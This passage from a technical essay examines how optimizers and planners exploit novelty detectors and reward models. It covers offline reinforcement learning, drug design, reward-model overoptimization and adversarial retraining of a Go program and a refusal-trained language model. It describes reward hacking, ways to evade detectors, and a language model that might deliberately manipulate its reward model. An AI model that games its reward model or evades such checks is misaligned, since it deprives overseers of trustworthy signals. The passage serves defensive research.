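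Their counterexample uses whole numbers as inputs. The class contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} in which i is 3 or more. Suppose the true set is {1, 2, 7}, but 7 is so rare that the sample contains only 1s and 2s, with plenty of each. The closure is {1, 2}, which isn't in the class. The learner instead picks a random number M from N possibilities and outputs {1, 2, M}. (If the sample contains a number above 2, the learner uses that number instead. If nearly all the examples are 1s, or nearly all are 2s, it outputs {1} or {2}.)

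M is almost certainly a bad input, but in the passive setting this has little effect on the false acceptance rate. The learner picks any given bad input with probability at most 1/N, so the rate is at most 1/N on average. If N is 10,000, the chance that the rate exceeds 1% is at most 1%.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that this trick works only for some classes. The class must have a finite VC dimension. For every sample, it must also contain a list of rules that fit the sample, with no input outside the closure accepted by more than a small share of them. The length of the list may depend on how small that share has to be, but not on the sample. The class containing only {0, 1} and {0, 2} fails this second condition. After a sample of 0s, both rules fit, and each also accepts either 1 or 2, so one of those two numbers is accepted by at least half the rules in any list. A learner allowed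 to output a rule outside the class can output {0}.

The trick fails against a planner that can read the finished rule. The average of 1/N applies to inputs chosen before the learner picks M, but this planner reads the rule and submits M. With N = 10,000, the detector then accepts a bad input at least 99.99% of the time, because M is bad unless it happens to be 7.

Hiding the rule only slows the planner down. If it can submit inputs and see the verdicts, it can try the possible values of M in turn and find the right one after about 5,000 attempts on average. The engineers could draw a new M for every input so that failed attempts revealed nothing, but each attempt would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so a planner with enough attempts would succeed.

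Ben-David and colleagues also describe a version without random choices, which sets M to the number of 1s in the sample. A planner that has the training data can calculate M exactly. If the planner knows only that the sample has 10,000 examples and that 1s and 2s are equally common, it can expect M to be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time, so about 200 guesses will usually be enough.

The detector that accepts only {1, 2} stops all of these attacks and raises a false alarm only on the rare occasions when 7 appears. Natarajan's condition remains correct for learners that must never falsely accept, as a planner's search requires. Attias and colleagues prove a similar result for inputs that move. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, every rule in the class rejects the same one, and the class isn't closed under intersection on the rest. Then for some distribution and some set of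 permitted moves, no proper learner can succeed.

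## What happens when an optimizer searches for whole designs or plans?

The closure rule stops any planner, but only if the designers have a concept class that contains the true set of good inputs. Nobody has such a class for the ways a robot can walk or the molecules that might treat a disease. Engineers in these fields usually train a model to predict how good a plan or design will be, then search for whatever the model rates highest. Some add a novelty detector to keep the search close to the training data. These optimizers can propose new designs as well as altered versions of known ones, so they resemble a planner more closely than most image attacks do.

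### Plans that halt at the edge of the data

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed log of past states, actions and results and can't try anything new. For the pump, the log might contain each minute's speed and temperature, what the operator did, and the readings a minute later. The learner can build a model of the pump from this log and search for the policy that earns the most reward in the model. But the model is unreliable where the log has few entries, and the search favours policies whose reward the model overestimates.

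In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) added a detector that labels each state-action pair known or unknown. In their theory, a pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the model's probability for every possible event in the next step is within α of the true probability. In practice, they train four neural networks on the same log, starting from different random weights, and label a pair unknown if any two networks' predictions for it are too far apart.

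Inside the model, an unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where it receives a penalty at every step. A policy therefore can't gain reward from the model's errors about unknown pairs.

Let R be the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, γ the factor by which each step's reward counts for less than the one before, and D the error in the model's distribution of starting states. For every policy, the value in the cautious model exceeds the true value by at most

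2R × D/(1 − γ) + 2γR × α/(1 − γ)².

This limit holds for all policies at once, so it contains no density ratio and doesn't weaken with more search. But it requires a very accurate model. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, a policy's value lies between −100 and 100, and the second term is 19,800α. Keeping that term below 1 requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000.

A strict detector may also rule out the best policy. The resulting loss is at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^T, where T is the step at which the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. With the same numbers, the loss is at most 1.3 if this happens at step 500 and at most 73 if it happens at step 100. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the log can do much better.

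They also give a number of recorded runs that is sufficient when the set of states is finite. It is proportional to ln(1/(δd))/d², where d is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair that the logged policy uses and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If d is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, that is about 12 million runs, ignoring constants.

The experiments used four simulated walking or hopping robots and five logs for each, with a million time steps per log. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of the 20 cases, and the next best method did in five. Without the detector, the same planner at first did about as well as some earlier methods, but on three of the four robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With the detector, performance rose steadily, and the cautious model never substantially overestimated that performance.

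Both cases used the same log, so the detector caused the difference in results. Stopping the search early could also have prevented much of the damage, but the engineers would have needed trials on the real robot to know when to stop. The content of the log also mattered. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced a log from a partly trained policy with an equally large one from random actions, the hopping robot's score fell from 3,642 to 2,354 and the four-legged robot's from 3,663 to 1,001.

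This planner optimizes directly against a model that includes the detector, much as an attacker with full knowledge would. But the guarantee doesn't cover the practical detector, because its four networks can agree on a wrong prediction. A stronger planner would be more likely to find an input where they do.

Halting the simulated run is one of several ways to discourage unfamiliar actions. MOPO, a similar method described in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward and lets the run continue. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the run at unfamiliar state-action pairs, but gives zero reward from then on instead of a large penalty.

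### Why the data need cover only one good plan

Penalizing uncertainty can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a pump has a million possible settings, and each trial of a setting gives a score between 0 and 1. If a setting has n trials, its average score is an estimate of its true quality. With 99% confidence, the estimates for all K settings are within

b = √(ln(200K)/(2n))

of the truth, where each setting has its own n. For a million settings, about 3,800 trials give a b of 0.05.

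A planner that picks the highest average needs about 3,800 trials of every setting, or 3.8 billion in total, to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. A pessimistic planner picks the setting with the highest lower limit, which is the average minus b, or zero for a setting nobody has tried. The true quality of its choice is at least that lower limit, which is at least as high as the best setting's lower limit. The best setting's lower limit is at most 2b below its true quality, so the pessimistic planner loses at most 0.1 if the best setting has 3,800 trials, even if most of the others have none.

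Searching a billion settings instead of a million raises the number of trials needed only from about 3,800 to 5,200, because the requirement again grows with the logarithm of the number of settings.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same change for whole policies. Guarantees without pessimism require data that cover every policy the learner might consider, but a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any single policy that the data cover well. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) obtains this kind of guarantee without an explicit model of the environment.

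*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) works from the set of hypotheses that fit the data, as the closure rule does. It uses that set to infer a lower limit on a policy's value, instead of penalizing each state and action separately. In problems described by d features, with few actions to choose from, this reduces the data needed by a factor of order d compared with the best earlier result.

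Pessimism can't make up for a log that contains no good plan. It also doesn't help with harm that the engineers don't measure, such as a slowly cracking bearing.

### Molecules that look too good

Chemists use similar searches to design drugs. A generator proposes molecules, and a model trained on laboratory data predicts their properties. The search can exploit the model's mistakes. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* gives the example of a docking score, which estimates how well a molecule fits a target protein. A generator can raise the score by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, even though these chains make the molecule harder to manufacture and less able to cross cell membranes.

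Chemists call the region where a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) used these domains to constrain a search for cancer drugs in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*. They wanted molecules that block a protein called EGFR, survive in the body and pass through membranes, and used a separate model to predict each property.

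Each molecule has a fingerprint of 2,048 yes-or-no features that record which small substructures it contains. The similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. For example, two molecules with 40 features each, 30 of them shared, have a similarity of 30/50, or 0.6. A molecule is inside a model's domain if its similarity to at least one training molecule reaches a threshold. This is the union-of-balls detector with fingerprints in place of measurements.

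A design earns zero reward unless it is inside all three domains. If the thresholds are too strict, the domains may not overlap, and if they are too loose, the predictions become unreliable. The system, DyRAMO, therefore searches for good thresholds as well as good molecules. It tries 40 of the 512,000 threshold combinations, using the results so far to choose the next one, and rates each by how strict the thresholds are and how well the top tenth of the resulting molecules score.

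DyRAMO chose similarities of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. Many of its designs contained a ring structure typical of known EGFR drugs. When Yoshizawa and colleagues removed the approved drugs from the training data, DyRAMO still generated one of them, gefitinib. Without the domains, the search found molecules with high predicted scores that looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. Both searches used the same prediction models and data, so the detector again accounts for the difference. But the evidence that the new designs would work is indirect, because it consists of predictions and resemblance to known drugs.

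The detector has two weaknesses that a stronger search could exploit. First, similar molecules sometimes have very different effects, which chemists call an activity cliff, so a molecule can be inside the domain and still have a wrong prediction. Second, DyRAMO will loosen a threshold if the predicted scores rise enough to compensate, so the optimizer has some influence over its own detector. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) avoided the second problem by fixing a limit before the search, based on each wing's distance from its 20 nearest training designs. It then used 60 external test runs to check whether its limits were cautious enough.

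DyRAMO's generator learns from the detector's outputs, as a planner with query access could. But it builds molecules piece by piece and keeps what scores well, without reasoning about where the detector might fail. Yoshizawa and colleagues expect new laboratory data to enlarge the domains, so the search could reach more molecules without lowering the thresholds. When they optimized 13 properties at once, most of the thresholds ended up low.

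Adding more designs of the same kind may help less. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out that a dataset may contain few designs from the region where the best ones are. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the main source of error, and argues that predicting the data accurately is not enough. A model that is exactly right about 999 designs but greatly overrates a worse one can pick that one, while a model that overrates every design by the same amount still picks the best.

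*ROOT* (2025) notes that the amount of available data limits all existing remedies. Its own method generates extra training data from artificial functions meant to resemble the real one, and this helps only to the extent that the functions do resemble it.

### Answers that please the reward model

Developers often train a language model to score highly with a reward model, a network that has learned from comparisons which of two answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this optimization goes too far. Because human labels are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized answers against those models and checked the results with the gold model.

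Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. When the system picks the best of n answers, the gold score rises above its starting value by about

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning the formula is d(α − β ln d). The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the best n were 33, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000 accurately.

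One example in the study is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, "A sponge" got the highest score from the small reward model. Out of a hundred, the highest score went to an answer about a tornado, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it went to an answer about a pothole. The gold model also scored that answer above the sponge, so the gold model has flaws too. The study measures only the difference between the two models, not the difference between the gold model and what people want.

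Training the reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.693, and 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times only reduced the loss to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The gold score also declined less with larger reward models.

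A penalty on KL divergence, like stopping early, ended the search sooner but didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also warn against applying their formulas to a language model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, since the language models they tested were too weak to do this.

The same pattern appears in recent systems that grade answers against a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the score on the training criteria kept rising to 72%.

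### How much search a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the original language model is at most

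σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

The proof combines two limits:

1. A policy that stays within a divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), even if it knows the quality of every answer.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The learner knows nothing about the others, so it can expect only average quality from them. The best of m draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average.

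The second limit rises very slowly with the number of relevant answers. Doubling it requires quadrupling the logarithm, which means going from a thousand relevant answers to roughly a trillion. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow no faster than ln(pM). For best-of-N selection, K is about ln N − 1, so N could grow roughly in proportion to M. The earlier bound for labelled examples similarly allowed the amount of search to grow in proportion to the number of examples. However, Aouad and colleagues' proof that learners can approach the limit supports a slower increase in N, in proportion to √M.

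They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With noisy labels, the ln M curve fitted that model's results slightly better than the √(ln M) curve. The experiments show that returns diminish steeply, but they don't firmly establish that the scores follow the square root.

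The bell curve is also an optimistic assumption because it makes disasters extremely rare. One catastrophic but highly rated answer could outweigh any average gain. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find the best N, which developers can't do when they have only the flawed reward model.

New comparisons help more if they cover the answers the search has started to find. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimization shrank when developers retrained the reward model between rounds, but that the improvement began to level off after three.

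### Penalizing strange answers

Another approach is to add a novelty detector to the reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers and tries to keep only information relevant to human preference. Before optimization starts, they calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists over ordinary answers. The strangeness of an answer with list s is its Mahalanobis distance,

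√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

which measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. If ordinary answers typically vary by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 counts as 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second.

Answers that exploited the reward model had a much larger Mahalanobis distance from the mean than normal ones. Plain distance and the angle between lists didn't separate them as clearly, and in a standard reward model such answers weren't reliably outliers. Miao and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training.

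GPT-4 compared answers from language models trained in different ways. On one set of requests for help, the Llama 2 model trained with InfoRM and the penalty won 59.8% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model, and lost 10.9%. Against one trained with InfoRM alone, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%, so most of the improvement came from the better reward model. The penalty helped more on prompts about harmful topics, where the model trained with it won 39.2% of comparisons against the InfoRM-only model and lost 16.3%.

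Training with the penalty also kept the number of outliers low, but this is weak evidence of safety because the penalty trains the language model to reduce the same distance that defines an outlier. The GPT-4 comparisons are a more independent check. This setting is fairly close to a planner working against its detector, since training adjusts the language model's weights to satisfy both the reward model and the detector. Miao and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

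In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward. Training the network requires prompts and the language model's own answers, but no human labels. The table shows the share of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

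| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The detector was trained only on GSM8K, yet on the other two tests, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than using the reward model at all. This may be partly because answers had to follow a set format to be marked correct, and familiar answers usually did. A more accurate prediction network was a worse detector, because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

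The detector improved these results without adding comparisons or reducing search. But the search only drew random answers and ranked them, which is much weaker than optimizing against the detector. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning problems.

A reward model isn't always more reliable on answers close to its training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared language models trained with stronger or weaker constraints to keep them near their starting point. The most constrained models gave answers closest to the reward model's training data, yet scores from several reward models trained for the same task differed most on those answers. The paper suggests the cause is a lack of variety in the answers, which a distance-based detector would miss.

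Developers still mainly limit the search. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated), most systems in 2026 use a KL penalty, while many other restraints appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

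## What reduces the number of examples needed?

Limiting a planner's search also limits how good its plans can be. Instead, engineers can supplement the detector's fixed set of ordinary examples with the planner's proposals or answers to the detector's queries, or retrain it on failures that earlier searches found. They can also make stronger assumptions about where the detector's inputs will come from.

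### Looking at the proposals first

A detector normally fixes its acceptance region before any test input arrives, so a planner that finds one gap can keep using it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner see a batch of test inputs before deciding which to reject. The opponent knows the training data, the algorithm and the true rule, has unlimited computing power, and can submit any inputs.

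The Rejectron algorithm takes n labelled examples from the ordinary distribution and n unlabelled test inputs. It assumes that some rule in the concept class makes no mistakes.

1. Pick a rule h that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for another rule that also fits all of them, but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, not counting inputs already rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and return to step 2.
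4. If there isn't, stop and label the remaining inputs with h.

When Rejectron stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. The true rule also fits the training examples, so if it disagreed with h on more of the batch than that, step 2 would have found a rule to continue with. This limit holds for every possible batch, so a planner gains nothing by adapting from one batch to the next.

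The algorithm also rejects few ordinary inputs. It never rejects a training example, and each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. A few rules therefore define the region it keeps, and a region that simple is unlikely to contain all n training examples but miss many new ordinary inputs. For a class of VC dimension V, Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to

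√(2V log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron then also rejects at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. For the pump's temperature intervals and 99% confidence, an ε of 10% requires about 5,500 training examples and as many test inputs. An ε of 1% requires about 830,000 of each. These numbers grow with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε in the passive setting, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can avoid this faster growth.

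A detector that judges test inputs together, rather than one at a time, can manage with only safe training examples. Suppose one narrow band of pump speeds is harmful, nobody knows where it is, and the log contains 10,000 safe speeds. The band must lie in a gap between neighbouring logged speeds. A detector that judges one input at a time can't tell which gap, which is why every learner fails on Garov and Chaudhuri's hidden point. But if a planner keeps submitting a harmful speed, its proposals all fall in the same gap. With 10,000 ordinary test inputs, each gap would contain about one on average, and the chance that any gap contained more than 20 is below 0.5%. The detector can therefore reject all the inputs in any gap that contains more than 20, and it will accept at most 20 harmful ones.

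Limiting the number of test inputs per gap doesn't help if one harmful run can wreck the pump, because the planner can submit the harmful speed once. The planner can also cause false alarms by submitting many proposals in safe gaps. Its 10,000 proposals can push 476 gaps over the limit, and the widest 476 gaps contain about 19% of ordinary inputs. Raising the limit to 100 test inputs per gap reduces that share to about 6%, but lets through five times as many harmful proposals.

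The general guarantee has the same weakness, since 1% of a batch of 830,000 is 8,300 mistakes. Engineers could set ε below 1/n, which permits no mistakes. Rejectron would then label an input only when every rule that fits the examples gives it the same label, as a KWIK learner does. But the general bound would no longer limit how many ordinary inputs it rejects. Seeing the batch therefore helps most against a planner that needs many acceptances, such as a spammer.

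The assumption that the class contains a perfect rule also matters. If the best rule errs on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates both stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on 56,000 lower-case letters, found one misclassified example of each of eight letters, and added 3,000 near-copies of each example to the test set. They trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the system rejected inputs that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, the system made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that evaluates each letter separately, misclassified the copies.

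### Asking about chosen inputs

In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and asks whether it is acceptable. An engineer might answer by running a test or consulting an expert. Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that uses these queries to learn half-planes without any false acceptances. Good examples alone cannot achieve this, no matter how many the learner has.

Suppose a pump setting is a speed and a temperature, and the safe settings lie on one side of an unknown straight line. The learner starts from the convex hull of its examples. At one corner of the hull, it extends the two edges that meet there to form a wedge containing the whole hull. It closes the wedge with a third line to make a triangle, then queries whether the triangle's three corners are safe. If all three are, it accepts the whole triangle. Otherwise, it tries the next corner of the hull.

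The detector never accepts a harmful setting, because if three points are on the safe side of a straight line, so is everything between them. At least one triangle must also pass. If we slide the true boundary towards the hull, it first touches the hull at a corner. The wedge at that corner opens away from the boundary, so all of it is safe.

The triangle generalizes to new inputs because triangles are a simple class, with a VC dimension of seven. For 1% false alarms and 99% confidence, the learner needs about 3,700 examples, ignoring constants, and at most three questions for each corner of the hull. For d measurements instead of two, Hanneke and colleagues' bounds are of the order of d² log d × log(1/ε)/ε examples and d³ log³ d × log(1/(εδ)) questions. For twenty measurements, that is roughly 550,000 examples and two million questions, again ignoring constants. Their algorithm can also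 be very slow, and they leave open whether a fast one exists.

When there are finitely many possible inputs, a learner can handle a class with such questions if and only if every sample of good inputs has a short certificate. A certificate is a series of questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, after which every rule that fits the answers accepts the whole sample. The learner then applies the closure rule to the rules that fit the answers.

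Short certificates reduce the number of examples needed because there are few of them. With d yes-or-no features and at most q questions, the learner can produce at most 2^((d+1)(q+1)) different detectors, so the counting argument for finite classes applies. For 20 features and ten questions, about 16,500 examples are enough for 1% false alarms with 99% confidence.

Asking questions can also help a learner find a single hidden flaw, if the results for other inputs indicate where it is. Suppose a valve has a million positions, and exactly one is harmful at full pressure. At low pressure, every position below the harmful one fails a test, and the rest pass. The learner can find the harmful position with about 20 low-pressure tests by halving the range each time. Hanneke and colleagues use a class of this form to show how much questions can help, because the closure rule would need examples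 of nearly every position. Without the low-pressure tests, the learner might also have to ask about nearly every position.

The same difficulty affects half-spaces when every feature is yes or no. A rule that compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold can exclude any single combination while accepting all the others. To certify that all combinations of 20 features are safe, the learner would therefore have to query every one of them, about a million in total. Continuous features would let it query points between these combinations, which yes-or-no features don't allow.

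As with the closure rule, the guarantee holds for any search if the class contains the true rule, but here the answers must also be correct. Correct answers may be hard to get because the corners of the triangle lie outside the examples, where a test could destroy the pump and experts have the least experience. Christiano's judge would face the same problem with a planner's strangest proposals.

### Assuming that inputs are spread out

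*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* gives the learner good examples and unlabelled samples from a reference distribution D. Let D* be the distribution of all the inputs, good and bad, that the detector will face. The paper assumes that for every set S of inputs,

D*(S) ≤ D(S)^(1/q)/σ,

where σ is a known number between 0 and 1, and q is a known number of at least 1. When q is 1, this caps the density ratio at 1/σ. A larger q allows more concentration. If q is 2 and σ is 1, a set with a reference probability of one in a million can have a true probability of up to one in a thousand.

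With this assumption, every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes and the class of rules that accept everything except one point. The learner looks for a rule that accepts nearly all the good examples and as few reference samples as possible. One such rule may not be enough, because the reference distribution can include regions where real inputs never occur, and the rule might reject those regions but accept real harmful inputs. So the learner repeats the search about 1/ε times, each time keeping only the reference samples from the region where the previous rule may be wrong. It accepts an input only if all the rules do.

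The learner needs about (V + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) samples of each kind, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When q and σ are both 1, learning an interval with 1% error and 99% confidence takes about 66,000 samples of each kind. If the inputs come from a planner that picks the best of 100 draws from D, σ falls to 1/100 and the number rises to 660 million. The number of samples grows with the square of the number of draws, whereas with labelled faults it grew only in proportion. Here too, the good examples must come from the inputs the planner chooses.

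The assumption allows some planners whose density ratio has no strict cap. If the ratio averages A over the planner's choices, the planner picks inputs from any set of reference probability p at most √(Ap) of the time, so the assumption holds with q = 2 and σ = 1/√A.

In a continuous space, a planner that always picks the same input violates the assumption for any σ and q. For the pump with 10^30 dial combinations, the assumption can hold, but if σ is 1/2, q must be about 100, and the formula then requires about 10^460 samples. The class of rules that exclude one point is learnable here only because the assumption makes it unlikely that anyone will submit the hidden harmful point when it is rare in the reference data, whereas a searching planner might submit it every time.

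### Retraining on the failures that search finds

Engineers can also let a planner attack the detector, label the harmful inputs it finds and train again. Suppose the detector takes a majority vote among the rules in a finite concept class H that fit every example so far. Each time it errs and the engineers supply the right answer, at least half of those rules are ruled out. The detector can therefore make at most log₂|H| errors, whatever the planner submits. For the pump's 501,501 intervals, the limit is 18 errors.

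With a perfectly precise sensor, the limit on errors disappears. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals are impossible to learn when an opponent picks inputs one at a time. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights can represent only finitely many rules, but that number can be as high as 2^16,000,000, so the same argument would allow 16 million errors. The engineers would also have to survive each error and notice that it had happened.

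Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested repeated retraining on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly judged safe, a mistake comparable to a false acceptance. Even amateur players can learn to avoid this mistake.

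In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training, and later versions stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which could query the program's network but not see its weights. One won 65% of games with a different ring. Another won 91% when the program searched less deeply, by tricking it into needlessly giving away two stones. The developer added positions from both attacks, but a new adversary won 75% of games with yet another ring. Training that adversary took 9% as much computation as training KataGo.

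Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of their own. In each round, the program trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved program. The final program beat all eight earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, trained against this final program, won 59% of games when the program used 4,096 steps of search per move, and 42% when it used 65,536. Training the ninth adversary took 26% as much computation as training the program.

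A separate adversary that had not taken part in the rounds won 81% of games at 512 search steps, using only 5% of the computation. It won 4% at 4,096 steps, so the retraining gave some protection when the program searched more deeply. The retraining also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 steps.

All the adversaries in the nine rounds used rings, which differed mainly in size, position and the stones inside them. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the program did not generalize well from one to the next. A program built on a different kind of network and trained from scratch lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack, so the network's design doesn't explain the weakness.

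Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and that ways of finding varied attacks with less computation would help to build such a collection.

Later experiments with text used more rounds or more attacks. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), 100 rounds of attack and retraining gradually raised a text classifier's accuracy under attack to just over 48%, compared with over 83% on ordinary text. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a steeper improvement for a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, with successful attacks on its training requests falling from 5,784 to 11 over repeated rounds. Against one version of a model in the same study, none of 227,944 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the engineers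 could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 76,000 attempts of the same kind would succeed. They would still know little about how the model would handle a new kind of attack. Similarly, the final Go program beat every adversary it trained against, but this did not show that it could beat new ones.
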